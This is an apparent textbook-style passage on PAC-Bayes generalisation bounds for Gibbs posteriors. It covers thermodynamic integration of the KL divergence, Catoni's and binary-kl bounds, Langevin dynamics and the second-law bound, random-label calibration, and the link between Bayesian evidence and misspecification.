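As β increases, the mean training error falls at a rate equal to the variance of the training error across the posterior. The mean stays constant only if all the predictors in the posterior have the same training error. The KL rises at β times that variance, so at a given β, reducing the mean training error by a further small amount ε raises the KL by βε nats. These relations don't apply to the population risk, which can rise with β.

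### The KL divergence as an area

Since Z = 1 at β = 0, integrating the first derivative gives

−ln Z = ∫₀^β R̂(G_γ) dγ

The log density ratio of G_β to P is −βR̂(h) − ln Z. Averaging it under G_β, we get

KL(G_β‖P) = ∫₀^β [ R̂(G_γ) − R̂(G_β) ] dγ

If we plot the mean training error against the inverse temperature, the KL divergence is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the curve's final height. For a single predictor h drawn from G_β, the log density ratio is the same integral with R̂(h) in place of R̂(G_β). If h makes no training errors, the log ratio is the whole area under the curve.

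This turns a quantity that looks impossible to compute in high dimensions into a series of averages. A bound can also distinguish two networks that both fit their training data perfectly, because a curve that drops steeply at small β encloses less area than one that drops late. Maurer and colleagues measured such a curve for a network that sorts MNIST digits into 0–4 and 5–9, using noisy training on 8,000 images to sample approximately from the Gibbs posterior. With true labels, the mean training error fell from 0.5 to 0.17 by β = 500 and to 0.1 by β = 1,000.

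The area depends on the shape of the curve as well as its two ends. Since the curve never rises, the area is at most β times the total drop in training error. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* derives a bound of about this size for a single draw. This bound is easy to compute because it requires only one sample from the prior and one from the posterior. At β = n, however, the complexity term divided by n is about equal to the drop, which is often 0.5 or more, and it does not shrink as n grows.

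Catoni used the area formula, which writes ln Z as an integral, in research on generalisation in 2007, with the population risk in the exponent instead of the training error. He also showed that the area under the training-error curve, averaged over training sets, is at most the area under the corresponding curve for the population risk. A prior that gives enough weight to predictors with low population risk therefore keeps the area under the training-error curve small on average. Maurer and colleagues later wrote that research on generalisation seems to have overlooked the formula, although physicists know it well.

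Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, used the integral to estimate the KL of Gibbs posteriors for small networks on MNIST, a method statisticians call thermodynamic integration. They drew samples at a series of inverse temperatures with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a random walk guided by gradients. Because this sampler needs gradients, they put a bounded version of the cross-entropy in the exponent instead of the error rate. The area formula holds for any loss in the exponent, and the resulting KL can still go into a bound on the error rate.

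Their largest improvement was on telling odd digits from even ones, with all 60,000 images and β = n.

| Posterior | Training error | Test error | KL per example | Binary-kl bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussians | 0.096 | 0.093 | 0.0105 | 0.164 |
| Gibbs (estimated) | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.0195 | 0.108 |

The Gibbs posterior has nearly twice the KL, about 1,170 nats, but its lower training error more than offsets this. On the full ten-class problem, the bound fell from 0.207 to 0.176. These numbers assume that the random walks had converged and that widely spaced samples are independent, and Ujváry and colleagues say that nobody can fully verify these assumptions. Under their most cautious method, the odd–even bound is 0.118, still well below the Gaussian one.

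Such an estimate must not understate the area under the curve. Maurer and colleagues use rectangles as tall as the curve is at their left edges, which always cover this area because the curve never rises. Ujváry and colleagues use trapezia, which follow the curve more closely but are certain to cover the area only where the curve is convex.

### A rare solution among random guessers

Suppose that predictors with zero training error have a total prior probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, that all the others are wrong on exactly half the training examples, and that n = 10,000. The partition function has two terms:

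Z ≈ e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ + e^{−β/2}

The posterior probability of the zero-error predictors is therefore 1/(1 + e^{1000 − β/2}). Moving to them increases the KL divergence from the prior by 1,000 nats and reduces the training error by 0.5, which is equivalent to β/2 nats. The two are equal at β = 2,000. The posterior changes abruptly around this value, with the zero-error predictors having 0.7 per cent of the probability at β = 1,990 and 99.3 per cent at β = 2,010.

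With δ = 0.05, the bounds are as follows.

| β | Training error | KL (nats) | Linear bound | Binary-kl bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.516 | 0.520 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 499 | 0.526 | 0.401 |
| 2,100 | 0.00 | 1,000 | 0.504 | 0.096 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1,000 | 0.225 | 0.096 |
| 40,000 | 0.00 | 1,000 | 0.525 | 0.096 |

The area formula gives the same KL. The curve stays at 0.5 until β = 2,000 and then drops to zero, so the area under it is 2,000 × 0.5 = 1,000. Increasing β further adds no area, so the KL levels off. Multiplying β by the total drop instead would give 5,000 nats at β = n, and a binary-kl bound of 0.39.

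The last three rows describe practically the same posterior, yet the linear bound ranges from 0.225 to 0.525. In the linear bound, β both determines the posterior and sets the weights of the terms in the inequality. The binary-kl bound has no such parameter, so it depends on β only through the posterior.

In less artificial problems, the training error usually falls gradually. Catoni multiplies the amount by which the mean training error exceeds its minimum by β, and defines the empirical dimension d as the largest value of this product over all β. The excess is therefore at most d/β. Integrating this bound shows that the KL is at most d ln(eβ/d) once β exceeds d, so it grows no faster than the logarithm of β. In the example above, d is just under 1,000.

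### A lookup table with random labels

Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and each predictor is a table listing a label, 0 or 1, for every possible input. Under the prior, each entry is an independent fair coin flip. There are so many possible inputs that no two training examples share one. Every predictor has a population error of 1/2, because the labels don't depend on the inputs.

The Gibbs factor exp(−βR̂(h)) splits into one factor per training example, equal to 1 if the entry is right and e^{−β/n} if it is wrong. The posterior therefore treats the entries independently, and each is wrong with probability

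q = 1/(1 + e^{β/n})

This is also the mean training error. Entries for inputs outside the training set remain fair coins and add nothing to the KL. Each of the n others moves from a probability of 1/2 to q, so

KL(G_β‖P) = n·kl(q‖1/2)

Since KL/n is kl(q‖1/2), the binary-kl bound is 1/2 at every β, apart from the log term. This equals the true error, however much the posterior memorises. The square-root bound exceeds 1/2 because it relies on Pinsker's inequality, which is strict whenever q is below 1/2. The table omits the terms that contain δ.

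| β/n | Training error | KL per example | Binary-kl | Square-root | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.328 | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.533 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.603 | 0.500 | 0.567 | 0.669 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.589 | 1.319 |

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the log term raises the binary-kl bound at β = n from 0.500 to 0.501.

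The example shows that the binary-kl bound can hardly be improved without further information. Any valid bound that uses only n, the training error and the KL must give at least 1/2 for these values, because the lookup table has these values and a population error of 1/2. If the binary-kl bound is loose for a real network with the same training error and KL, it is loose because the network differs from the lookup table in some way that those two quantities don't measure.

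At β = n/16, Maurer and colleagues' network reached a mean training error of 0.17 on MNIST, while the lookup table still has a training error of 0.484.

### The scales √n and n

Each additional training mistake raises R̂ by 1/n and so multiplies a predictor's weight by e^{−β/n}. With 10,000 examples and β = √n = 100, each mistake multiplies the weight by about 0.99, so 100 extra mistakes reduce it by a factor of e. With β = n, one extra mistake reduces it by that much.

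A predictor that is wrong half the time makes 5,000 mistakes on the training set on average, with a standard deviation of 50. At β = √n, making 50 fewer mistakes by chance raises its weight by a factor of e^{0.5}, or about 1.6, so luck has little influence on the posterior. At β = n, the same luck raises it by a factor of e⁵⁰, and if the prior contains enough predictors, the posterior will consist largely of those that were lucky on this training set.

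The term β/(8n) in the linear bound accounts for this risk. It is 0.00125 at β = 100 and n = 10,000, but 0.125 at β = n. At β = n, the linear bound on the error rate is therefore at least 12.5 per cent, even for a posterior with no training error and no divergence from the prior. When β is greater than 8n, the bound exceeds 1 and is vacuous.

For the lookup table, this added term is almost exactly as large as it needs to be. At β = n, the free energy is 0.380, so a valid bound must add at least 0.120 to reach the true error of 0.5. The term is larger than necessary when errors are rare, because the training error then fluctuates much less than Hoeffding's lemma allows for.

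The best β for the linear bound is √(8n(KL + ln(1/δ))), so its growth with n depends on how the KL grows. If the KL stays constant, as it does when the learner chooses from a fixed, finite list of predictors, the best β is proportional to √n. If the KL grows in proportion to n, so does the best β. In the example with a KL of 1,000 nats and 10,000 examples, the best β is 8,958, or about 0.9n.

Another reason to use β proportional to n comes from Alquier and colleagues, who distinguish problems in which only a Hoeffding-type inequality holds from those that satisfy a Bernstein assumption. Roughly, this assumption requires that a predictor whose risk is close to the best possible also makes nearly the same mistakes as the best predictor. Comparisons between good predictors then contain little noise, and a posterior with β = cn, for a suitable constant c, can approach the best risk at a rate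 near 1/n instead of 1/√n. The resulting guarantee depends on the unknown best risk, so nobody can compute it from the data. Setting β = n also gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior when the loss is the negative log-likelihood.

### What Catoni's tighter form changes

With b = β/n, Catoni's bound from the previous section depends on Q only through βR̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P), which is β times the quantity we minimised at the start. The bound increases with that sum, so the same Gibbs posterior is optimal for a fixed β, and its bound simplifies to

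R(G_β) ≤ [ 1 − (δZ)^{1/n} ] / (1 − e^{−β/n})

Let F be the free energy plus ln(1/δ)/β. When β is small compared with n, Catoni's bound is about F + βF(1 − F)/(2n). The linear bound is F + β/(8n), which replaces F(1 − F) with its largest possible value, 1/4. Catoni's penalty for a high β therefore shrinks along with the free energy.

In the example with the rare solution, Catoni's bound is 0.151 at β = n, compared with 0.225 for the linear bound. At β = 4n, Catoni's bound is 0.097 and the linear bound is 0.525. For the lookup table, Z^{1/n} is (1 + e^{−β/n})/2, so Catoni's bound, like the binary-kl bound, is exactly 1/2 at every β, ignoring the δ term.

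If no predictor fits the training data perfectly, a large β still pushes the bound toward 1, because the product βR̂(Q) keeps growing with β.

### Choosing β after seeing the data

For the linear bound and Catoni's bound, the learner can compute the Gibbs posterior at each β on a grid like the one in the previous section and keep the posterior with the smallest bound. In the example with the rare solution, the powers of e between 1 and 10,000 make a grid of ten values. The best is e⁹, about 8,100, which gives a linear bound of 0.225. With the ideal β and no grid, the bound would be 0.224.

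A grid doesn't need an upper limit. Catoni uses all the powers αᵏ, with α > 1 and k = 0, 1, 2, …, and gives αᵏ a failure probability of δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)), so that the probabilities add up to δ. This increases the ln(1/δ) term at αᵏ by ln((k + 1)(k + 2)), which is 4.7 nats when α = e and k = 9.

The binary-kl bound contains no β, so it needs no grid at all. A looser version, due to Thiemann, Igel, Wintenberger and Seldin, is easier to minimise:

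R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q)/(1 − λ/2) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (nλ(1 − λ/2))

This bound holds for all λ between 0 and 2 at once, and for a given λ its minimiser is the Gibbs posterior with β = λn. The learner can therefore alternate between updating the posterior and updating λ. Ujváry and colleagues fixed λ = 1, so their posterior had β = n. With λ = 1, the bound for the rare solution is 0.202, about twice the binary-kl bound.

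A poor choice of β does more harm with a Gibbs posterior than with the predictor that has the lowest training error. Alquier explains that β enters only the bound for the lowest-error predictor, so a bad value loosens the guarantee but leaves the predictor unchanged. With a Gibbs posterior, a bad value also changes the predictions. He warns that the β that minimises a loose bound is unlikely to work well in practice.

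Suppose that the zero-error predictors are rarer, with a prior probability of e⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰, and everything else stays the same. The linear bound is at least 0.548 for a posterior on those predictors but can be as low as 0.512 for the prior, so a learner that minimises it would choose a small β and keep guessing at random. The binary-kl bound is 0.452 for a posterior on the zero-error predictors and 0.520 for the prior, so a learner that minimises this bound would choose β above 12,000 and fit the data.

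## Langevin training and bounds at low temperature

The Gibbs posterior has a simple formula, but nobody can sample a network from it directly, because its normalising constant is an average over every setting of the weights. Langevin dynamics samples from the posterior approximately without computing that constant. It is gradient descent with weight decay and added Gaussian noise, so it resembles how people train networks in practice.

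### Gradient descent with noise

Let w be the vector of weights and L(w) the average training loss. L has to be differentiable, so it is usually a form of cross-entropy. The prior P gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². In continuous time, Langevin dynamics is

dw = −∇L(w) dt − (w/βσ²) dt + √(2/β) dB

where B is Brownian motion, the limit of many tiny, independent Gaussian steps. The first term reduces the loss, the second pulls the weights towards zero, and the third scatters them. A large β means little noise, or a low temperature.

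To see where this process settles, imagine training a huge number of networks at once, and let p(w) be their density. The first two terms move the networks down the slope of L(w) + ‖w‖²/(2βσ²), while the noise moves them from crowded regions to emptier ones. The net flow at w is

−p(w) [∇L(w) + w/βσ²] − ∇p(w)/β

This is zero everywhere if ∇p/p = −β∇L − w/σ², which means that p(w) is proportional to exp(−βL(w)) · exp(−‖w‖²/2σ²). That is the Gibbs posterior with L in the exponent, and once the networks have this distribution, they keep it. If the loss were constant, their distribution would converge to the prior. The weight decay has to be 1/(βσ²), since any other value would lead to the Gibbs posterior of a different prior.

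A computer has to take steps of some finite size η:

w ← w − η∇L(w) − ηw/(βσ²) + √(2η/β) ξ

where ξ is a fresh standard Gaussian vector. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) uses this update but estimates the gradient from a random minibatch of the training data. In the MNIST runs of Maurer and colleagues, η was 0.01 and σ was 5. At β = 8,000, each step then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.0016 to every weight and shrinks the weight by one part in 20 million.

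SGLD only approximates the Gibbs posterior, because finite steps shift the stationary distribution and training stops before the process reaches it. In continuous time, the KL divergence from the Gibbs posterior shrinks at least as fast as e^{−2αt/β}, where the log-Sobolev constant α reflects how easily the process moves between separate regions of low loss. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, note that α typically falls exponentially as the temperature decreases. At low temperature, the time needed to guarantee convergence can therefore be far longer than any real training run.

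### A bound that holds at every training time

Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, found a bound that doesn't require p_t, the distribution of the weights at time t, to converge to the Gibbs posterior G. Their argument relies on the fact that KL(p_t‖G) never increases during training.

The proof compares two runs of the same process, one started from p_t and the other from G, and considers the joint distribution of the weights now and a moment later in each run. Both runs follow the same transition rule, so the KL divergence between these joint distributions is KL(p_t‖G). Discarding the earlier weights can't increase the divergence. The run started from G still has distribution G, so what remains is the divergence between the other run's later distribution and G. If G were uniform, the result would mean that entropy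 never decreases, which is why Harel and colleagues call it a generalised second law of thermodynamics.

Now start training from the prior, so that p₀ = P. Since G has density e^{−βL}/Z relative to P,

KL(p_t‖P) = KL(p_t‖G) − βE_{p_t}[L] − ln Z

KL(P‖G) = βE_P[L] + ln Z

By the second law, KL(p_t‖G) is at most KL(P‖G). Substituting this into the first line cancels ln Z and leaves

KL(p_t‖P) ≤ β( E_P[L] − E_{p_t}[L] ) ≤ βE_P[L]

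At any moment in training, the KL divergence from the prior is at most β times the amount by which the average training loss has fallen. For the Gibbs posterior itself, this is the rectangle that encloses the area from the previous section. With the second, simpler limit, the square-root bound becomes

R(p_t) ≤ R̂(p_t) + √( (βE_P[L] + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

As before, R and R̂ can be error rates even though L is not. The initial loss E_P[L] is usually around 1 or less for a two-class problem. For example, a network of any size that starts by giving each class a probability of one half has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. The added term therefore doesn't depend on the number of weights or the length of training, and we can calculate it before training starts.

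This bound avoids drawbacks of earlier bounds for Langevin dynamics. Harel and colleagues list some bounds that depend on the size of the gradients along the training path and others that contain a factor such as e^{4βC}, where C is a limit on the loss. With C = 1 and β = 100, that factor is e⁴⁰⁰.

The bound assumes that training starts from the prior, that the weight decay matches the prior, that the noise has the same strength in every direction, and that the process runs in continuous time on a smooth loss. A mismatch between the initial weights and the weight decay adds to the KL in proportion to the number of weights affected. If the initial variance is half what the weight decay implies, each weight adds 0.097 nats, or about 35,000 nats for a network of 365,000 weights. Without weight decay or some other limit on the weights, there is no stationary probability distribution, and the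 argument doesn't apply.

The required weight decay is too weak to explain good generalisation by itself. Harel and colleagues prove that networks of fixed depth can fit any labelling of m points using a number of weights proportional to m, even when the weights stay about as small as they are at standard initialisation.

### What the bound gives on small datasets

Harel and colleagues trained networks with SGLD on two-class versions of standard image datasets. For MNIST, they divided the ten digits into two groups of five and used a fully connected network with four hidden layers and about 365,000 weights. The table shows the sum of the training error and their bound on the generalization gap. The last column shows the binary-kl bound for the same KL, βE_P[L], using an initial loss of 0.727, which their figures imply.

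| β/n | Training error | Test error | Square-root bound | Binary-kl bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.107 | 0.116 | 0.212 | 0.183 |
| 0.15 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.283 | 0.215 |
| 0.4 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.409 | 0.329 |
| 0.7 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.525 | 0.453 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.619 | 0.557 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.862 | 0.781 |
| no noise | 0.0001 | 0.023 | vacuous | vacuous |

The test error falls as the noise decreases, but both bounds rise. They are smallest at β = 0.03n, where the network makes about five times as many test errors as without noise. The smallest bound in these experiments was for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. At the strongest noise level, the training error was 0.075, the test error 0.103 and the square-root bound 0.134.

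These figures are bounds that would hold if the approximation were exact. They are not strictly certified, because SGLD takes finite steps and the networks' ReLU units make the loss non-smooth.

### Why the bound fails above β = n

The bound is the training error plus a term that depends only on β, n, δ and the initial loss. At initialisation, the output weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so the average loss on an image is the same for either label. Randomising the labels therefore does not change this term.

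The bound is still useful at small β because the training error is higher for random labels. With coin-flip labels the population error is one half. At β = 0.03n, the square-root bound adds 0.105, so the training error on these labels must be at least 0.395 with high probability. The noise prevents the network from memorising them, so a training error of 0.107 at this temperature is good evidence that the network has found a real pattern.

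When β is large, the noise no longer prevents memorisation. For a network with zero training error and an initial loss of ln 2, the binary-kl bound is about 1 − 2^{−β/n}, which reaches one half at β = n and 0.996 at β = 8n. A better proof can't tighten the bound as long as it depends only on those quantities, because the bound must also hold for random labels. Maurer and colleagues raise this objection to a family of bounds for the Gibbs posterior, which grow like β/n or √(β/n).

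Optimisation results show the same conflict. Tsipory and colleagues used a version of the second-law argument to prove that Langevin training of very wide, smooth networks reaches a low squared loss. Their theorem requires β to be at least of order n/λ₁, where λ₁ measures how distinct the training inputs are. Since λ₁ can't exceed a constant, β must be at least of order n. The theorem assumes only that the labels are bounded, so it applies to random labels too. The requirement on β therefore makes sense, because the second-law bound rules out memorising random labels when β is much smaller than n.

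For learnable data, a smaller β can be enough. For linear regression with d weights, Harel and colleagues calculated that the noise adds about d/(2β) to both the training loss and the population loss. If β is much larger than d but much smaller than n, the noise adds little to either loss and the bound on the gap between them is small. Deep networks usually have more weights than examples, so this calculation gives no such range for them. Yet the MNIST network had a training error of 5 per cent at β = 9,000, although its number of weights was 40 times β.

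### Using the whole temperature curve

The second-law bound uses only the loss at the start of training. Maurer and colleagues replaced most of it with the area under the curve of mean training loss against inverse temperature. Let c_t be KL(p_t‖G) divided by its initial value KL(P‖G). The first line of the second-law derivation then gives

KL(p_t‖P) ≤ c_t · βE_P[L] + (1 − c_t) ∫₀^β E_{G_γ}[L] dγ

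At the start of training, c_t is 1 and the right side equals Harel and colleagues' limit, βE_P[L]. As the process approaches the Gibbs posterior, c_t falls to zero, leaving only the area. The area depends on the labels and is smaller than βE_P[L] whenever the loss falls as β increases.

Suppose the mean loss starts at 0.5 for both true and random labels, and falls almost to zero by β = n/8 for the true labels but not until β = 4n for the random ones. If both curves fall in a straight line, the areas under them are n/32 and n. With zero training error, the binary-kl bound is then about 0.03 for the true labels and 0.63 for the random ones. Raising β further barely changes either bound, since the curves are already near zero. The training loss at high temperature, where memorising is difficult, can therefore predict the test error of a network trained at low temperature.

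To test this, Maurer and colleagues trained networks on 8,000 examples each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The MNIST task was again to separate digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the CIFAR-10 task was to separate animals from vehicles. They used a bounded form of cross-entropy and ran SGLD at β = 0 and at values doubling from 500 to 64,000, or 8n. They ended each run once a slow running average of the loss stopped falling, and used a faster running average to estimate the mean loss at that temperature. They then repeated the experiments with random labels.

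At β = 64,000, the fully connected networks with two hidden layers had a training error of about 0.1 or less on the random labels, so they had memorised most of those labels. The bound was above one half for the random labels, as it should be. For the true labels, the bound was 0.086 on MNIST and 0.227 on CIFAR-10, compared with test errors of 0.050 and 0.172.

### Calibration with random labels

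The theorem does not give these bounds for the measured areas. A rigorous version has to add a term for the sampler's error, which grows with the step size and the number of weights, and even the smallest network had 392,500 weights. Maurer and colleagues calculate that, even with optimistic values for the other constants, distinguishing β from 2β with the theory would require a step size of around 10⁻⁷. They used 0.01 for MNIST and 0.005 for CIFAR-10.

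They therefore calibrated the areas using only training data. A network can't do better than an error of one half on new coin-flip labels, so they looked for the smallest factor r such that multiplying the random-label area by r keeps the bound at or above one half at every temperature. They then multiplied the true-label area by the same r. This assumes that the KL divergences for true and random labels are in the same ratio as the measured areas.

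The table shows the factors and results for six networks. FC-2 and FC-3 are fully connected networks with two and three hidden layers, and LeNet-5 and VGG-16 are convolutional. The last column gives the test error after ordinary SGD.

| Data, network | r | Bound, β = 1,000 | Bound, β = 64,000 | SGLD test error, β = 64,000 | SGD test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FC-2 | 0.77 | 0.177 | 0.086 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
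| MNIST, FC-3 | 0.26 | 0.235 | 0.131 | 0.055 | 0.036 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.08 | 0.089 | 0.038 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, FC-2 | 0.89 | 0.291 | 0.227 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| CIFAR-10, FC-3 | 0.24 | 0.364 | 0.281 | 0.178 | 0.142 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.18 | 0.233 | 0.203 | 0.090 | 0.093 |

On both datasets, the bound at β = 1,000 ranks the three networks in the same order as their test errors at β = 64,000. This supports the claim that performance at high temperature predicts performance at low temperature, though three networks per dataset is a small sample.

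Every r in the table is below 1, so calibration always made the bound smaller. For LeNet-5, it divided the measured area by about 12. Some reduction is reasonable, because the rectangles used to estimate the area are too tall and imperfect sampling probably overstates the mean loss. But calibration can also reduce the area too much. For the PAC-Bayes bound to hold on random labels, the KL for those labels must be large enough to raise the bound to at least one half. Calibration takes this minimum as the KL at the temperature that determines r. If the actual KL on random labels is larger, the estimate for true labels is also too small.

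Maurer and colleagues state that the calibrated figure is an upper bound if the PAC-Bayes bound is tight on random labels and the ratio assumption holds. The binary-kl bound is tight for the lookup table in the previous section, but a real network's weights may move further from the prior than memorising the labels requires. For the ratio assumption, Maurer and colleagues sketch an argument from Bayesian linear regression, where the part of the KL that depends on the labels stays constant as β grows while the rest grows logarithmically, so the labels account for a shrinking share of the KL. They also repeated the main experiment with ten random seeds, and r barely changed (0.75 ± 0.02 for MNIST and 0.84 ± 0.02 for CIFAR-10), which shows that the factor is reproducible but doesn't establish that it is correct.

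The stronger evidence is that the calibrated bound was above the test error in every case tested, including SVHN. The calibrated bound is best understood as a prediction method with a good record so far, because on a new dataset it would not have the 1 − δ guarantee that a PAC-Bayes bound normally provides.

The predictions are less precise on the full ten-class MNIST task. A fully connected network had a test error of 0.034 and a bound of 0.247, and a convolutional network had a test error of 0.018 and a bound of 0.2025. For the same architectures, the best risk certificates are 0.316 and 0.217 when networks are trained to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound with a data-independent prior. The comparison favours the calibrated bounds above, because they are not rigorous and the certificates are.

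### From SGLD to ordinary SGD

Most people train networks without adding Gaussian noise. Maurer and colleagues point out that SGD can be seen as the zero-temperature limit of SGLD, and suggest that bounds for SGLD at very low temperature may also apply to SGD. In their six comparisons, the SGD test error was always below the calibrated SGLD bound. They call these results preliminary, and no theorem connects the SGD test error to the SGLD bound.

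SGD's choice of minibatches adds some noise, but the second-law argument can't easily use it. Harel and colleagues explain that this noise is stronger in some directions than others and may be absent in many. The stationary distribution is then usually unknown. It may also lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the weight space, in which case its KL divergence from a Gaussian prior is infinite. Large steps are also a problem because they change the stationary distribution in ways that depend on the shape of the loss. One remedy is to accept or reject each step at random, using a rule that makes the Gibbs posterior exactly stationary, but the resulting algorithm is no longer ordinary SGD.

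The added noise also does not seem to explain why these networks generalise. On MNIST, the test error was 0.028 at β = n and 0.023 without noise. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, it was 0.0675 in both cases. Noise helped more on an artificial task in which the label is the parity of three hidden bits out of 70. On that task, networks overfitted when β was n² or more and did better with β between 1.5n and 12n. A full explanation of why SGD works on images has to cover the case without noise, where the second-law bound is infinite.

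Another approach follows the training path step by step, so it can handle finite steps and minibatches. *Statistical and Privacy Guarantees for Deep M-Regression via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2026) compares SGLD with a reference process that has the same starting distribution and noise but no gradient. The end point of the reference process serves as the prior. At each step, the two processes make Gaussian moves with the same covariance and with means that differ by the gradient update ηg. The KL divergence between these moves is

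‖ηg‖² / (2 · 2η/β) = ηβ‖g‖²/4

and adding up its average over all steps gives an upper limit on the KL at the end. With η = 0.01, β = 60,000 and a gradient of length 0.1, each step adds 1.5 nats, so 10,000 steps add 15,000. This sum depends on the labels through the gradients, but unlike the second-law bound it grows with training time. It also becomes infinite as the noise vanishes.

For SGD itself, one can perturb the weights in the analysis instead of in training. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) bounds the gap by adding a perturbation to the final weights. One term measures how much information the perturbed weights carry about each training example, and another corrects for how much the perturbation changes the loss on training and new examples. The bound uses the perturbation that minimizes the total. If the loss is flat around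 the final weights, even a large perturbation changes it little, so the correction stays small.

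## Bayesian posteriors, noisy labels and cold temperatures

PAC-Bayes bounds hold for any β chosen in advance. Bayes' rule corresponds to β = n when the loss is the negative log-likelihood, which makes n a natural default. However, some problems call for a smaller β, and Bayesian neural networks often predict better with a much larger one.

### Bayes' rule as a special case

Suppose a network with weights w gives each label y a probability p(y|x, w), and let the loss be −ln p(y|x, w). The average training loss is then

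R̂(w) = −(1/n) ln p(S|w)

where p(S|w), the likelihood, is the product of the probabilities that the network gives to the n training labels. At β = n, the Gibbs factor exp(−nR̂(w)) equals p(S|w). The Gibbs posterior is therefore the prior times the likelihood, rescaled to sum to 1, which is Bayes' rule.

The partition function Z becomes the average of p(S|w) under the prior. Statisticians call this the marginal likelihood or the evidence. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, used this to connect the evidence with PAC-Bayes bounds. For the Bayesian posterior G,

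R̂(G) + KL(G‖P)/n = −(1/n) ln Z

The left side is the part of the linear bound that depends on the posterior, and the right side is the negative log evidence per example. For instance, if the prior gives the labels of 10,000 examples a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰⁰, both sides equal 0.2 nats.

### Choosing models by their evidence

Bayesian statisticians often compare models by their evidence. With L candidate models, each with its own prior and a failure probability of δ/L, the bound for model i is

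−(1/n) ln Z_i + ln(L/δ)/n + a constant

If the constant is the same for every model, the model with the highest evidence also has the smallest bound. Germain and colleagues illustrated this by fitting 15 noisy points from a sine curve with polynomials of degree 1 to 7. The KL divergence rose with every added degree, while the training loss dropped sharply from degree 2 to degree 3 and only slightly after that. The evidence was highest at degree 3, and the loss on 1,000 new points tended to rise beyond degree 4.

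Averaging over the models gives a bound at least as small as selecting one, because it replaces the largest Z_i/L with the sum of all the Z_i/L, which is at least as large. Averaging lowers the bound by at most (ln L)/n.

Whether the evidence and the bound rank models the same way depends on the form of the bound. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) points out that the log evidence contains the KL itself, whereas McAllester's bound contains its square root. For instance, with losses between 0 and 1 and 10,000 training examples, model A might have a training loss of 0.30 and a KL of 100 nats, and model B a training loss of 0.28 and a KL of 250 nats. The negative log evidence per example is then 0.310 for A and 0.305 for B, so B has the higher evidence. Ignoring small corrections, the square-root bound is 0.371 for A and 0.392 for B, so A has the better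 bound.

The evidence Z also depends on how well a model predicts after seeing only some of the training examples. By the chain rule of probability, −ln Z is the total log loss from predicting each training label with a posterior based only on the examples before it. Suppose one model has a log loss of 2 nats on each of the first 100 examples and 0.1 on each of the next 900, while another has a loss of 0.25 on every example. Their totals are 290 and 250 nats, so the second model has higher evidence even though the first predicts better by the end.

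### The trouble with log loss

For a loss between a and b, Hoeffding's lemma at β = n adds a constant (b − a)²/8 to these bounds, however many examples there are. If a classifier gives every label a probability of at least 0.001, its log loss can be as high as 6.9 nats, and the constant is 6.0 nats. Guessing uniformly among ten classes has a log loss of only 2.3 nats, so the bound is vacuous. Without a minimum probability, the log loss is unbounded and Hoeffding's lemma doesn't apply.

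Germain and colleagues therefore assumed that the loss is sub-gamma, which allows heavier tails than a normal distribution. The constant is then s²/(2(1 − c)), where s² reflects the variance of the loss and c the weight of its tail. In a linear regression with 20 inputs, the constant was only 0.14 nats. But s² includes the number of inputs times the prior variance, so a broad prior on many weights makes the constant large again.

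Setting β = √n makes the extra term vanish as n grows. The resulting bound was good only with about 100,000 examples or more in the same regression problem, and the Bayesian posterior doesn't minimise it. The bounds therefore don't identify β = n as the best temperature.

### When Bayes' rule overfits

The standard argument for β = n assumes that some setting of the parameters describes how the labels arise. If none does, the model is misspecified. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found a simple problem of this kind where the posterior doesn't settle on the best available approximation, though many statisticians had expected that it would.

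They flipped a fair coin for each data point. On heads, x was uniform between −1 and 1, and y was noise around zero. On tails, both x and y were exactly zero. The model was a polynomial of degree up to 50 plus noise of constant variance. It was wrong only about the noise. It included the true curve, y = 0, with substantial prior probability. With 100 points, the Bayesian posterior nevertheless gave a wiggly curve that predicted badly. In experiments of this kind, the posterior moved to more and more complex models as they added data. When they removed the points at (0, 0), which lie exactly on the true curve, Bayes' rule worked well.

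The overfitting comes from the difference between a single predictor and an average of many. Polynomials that agree near x = 0 and disagree elsewhere can produce an average prediction that is narrow at zero and wide everywhere else. This average has a lower log loss on the data than any single polynomial with constant noise. It can therefore have an excellent log loss while its mean curve has a large squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that Bayes' rule is fine for someone who cares only about log loss.

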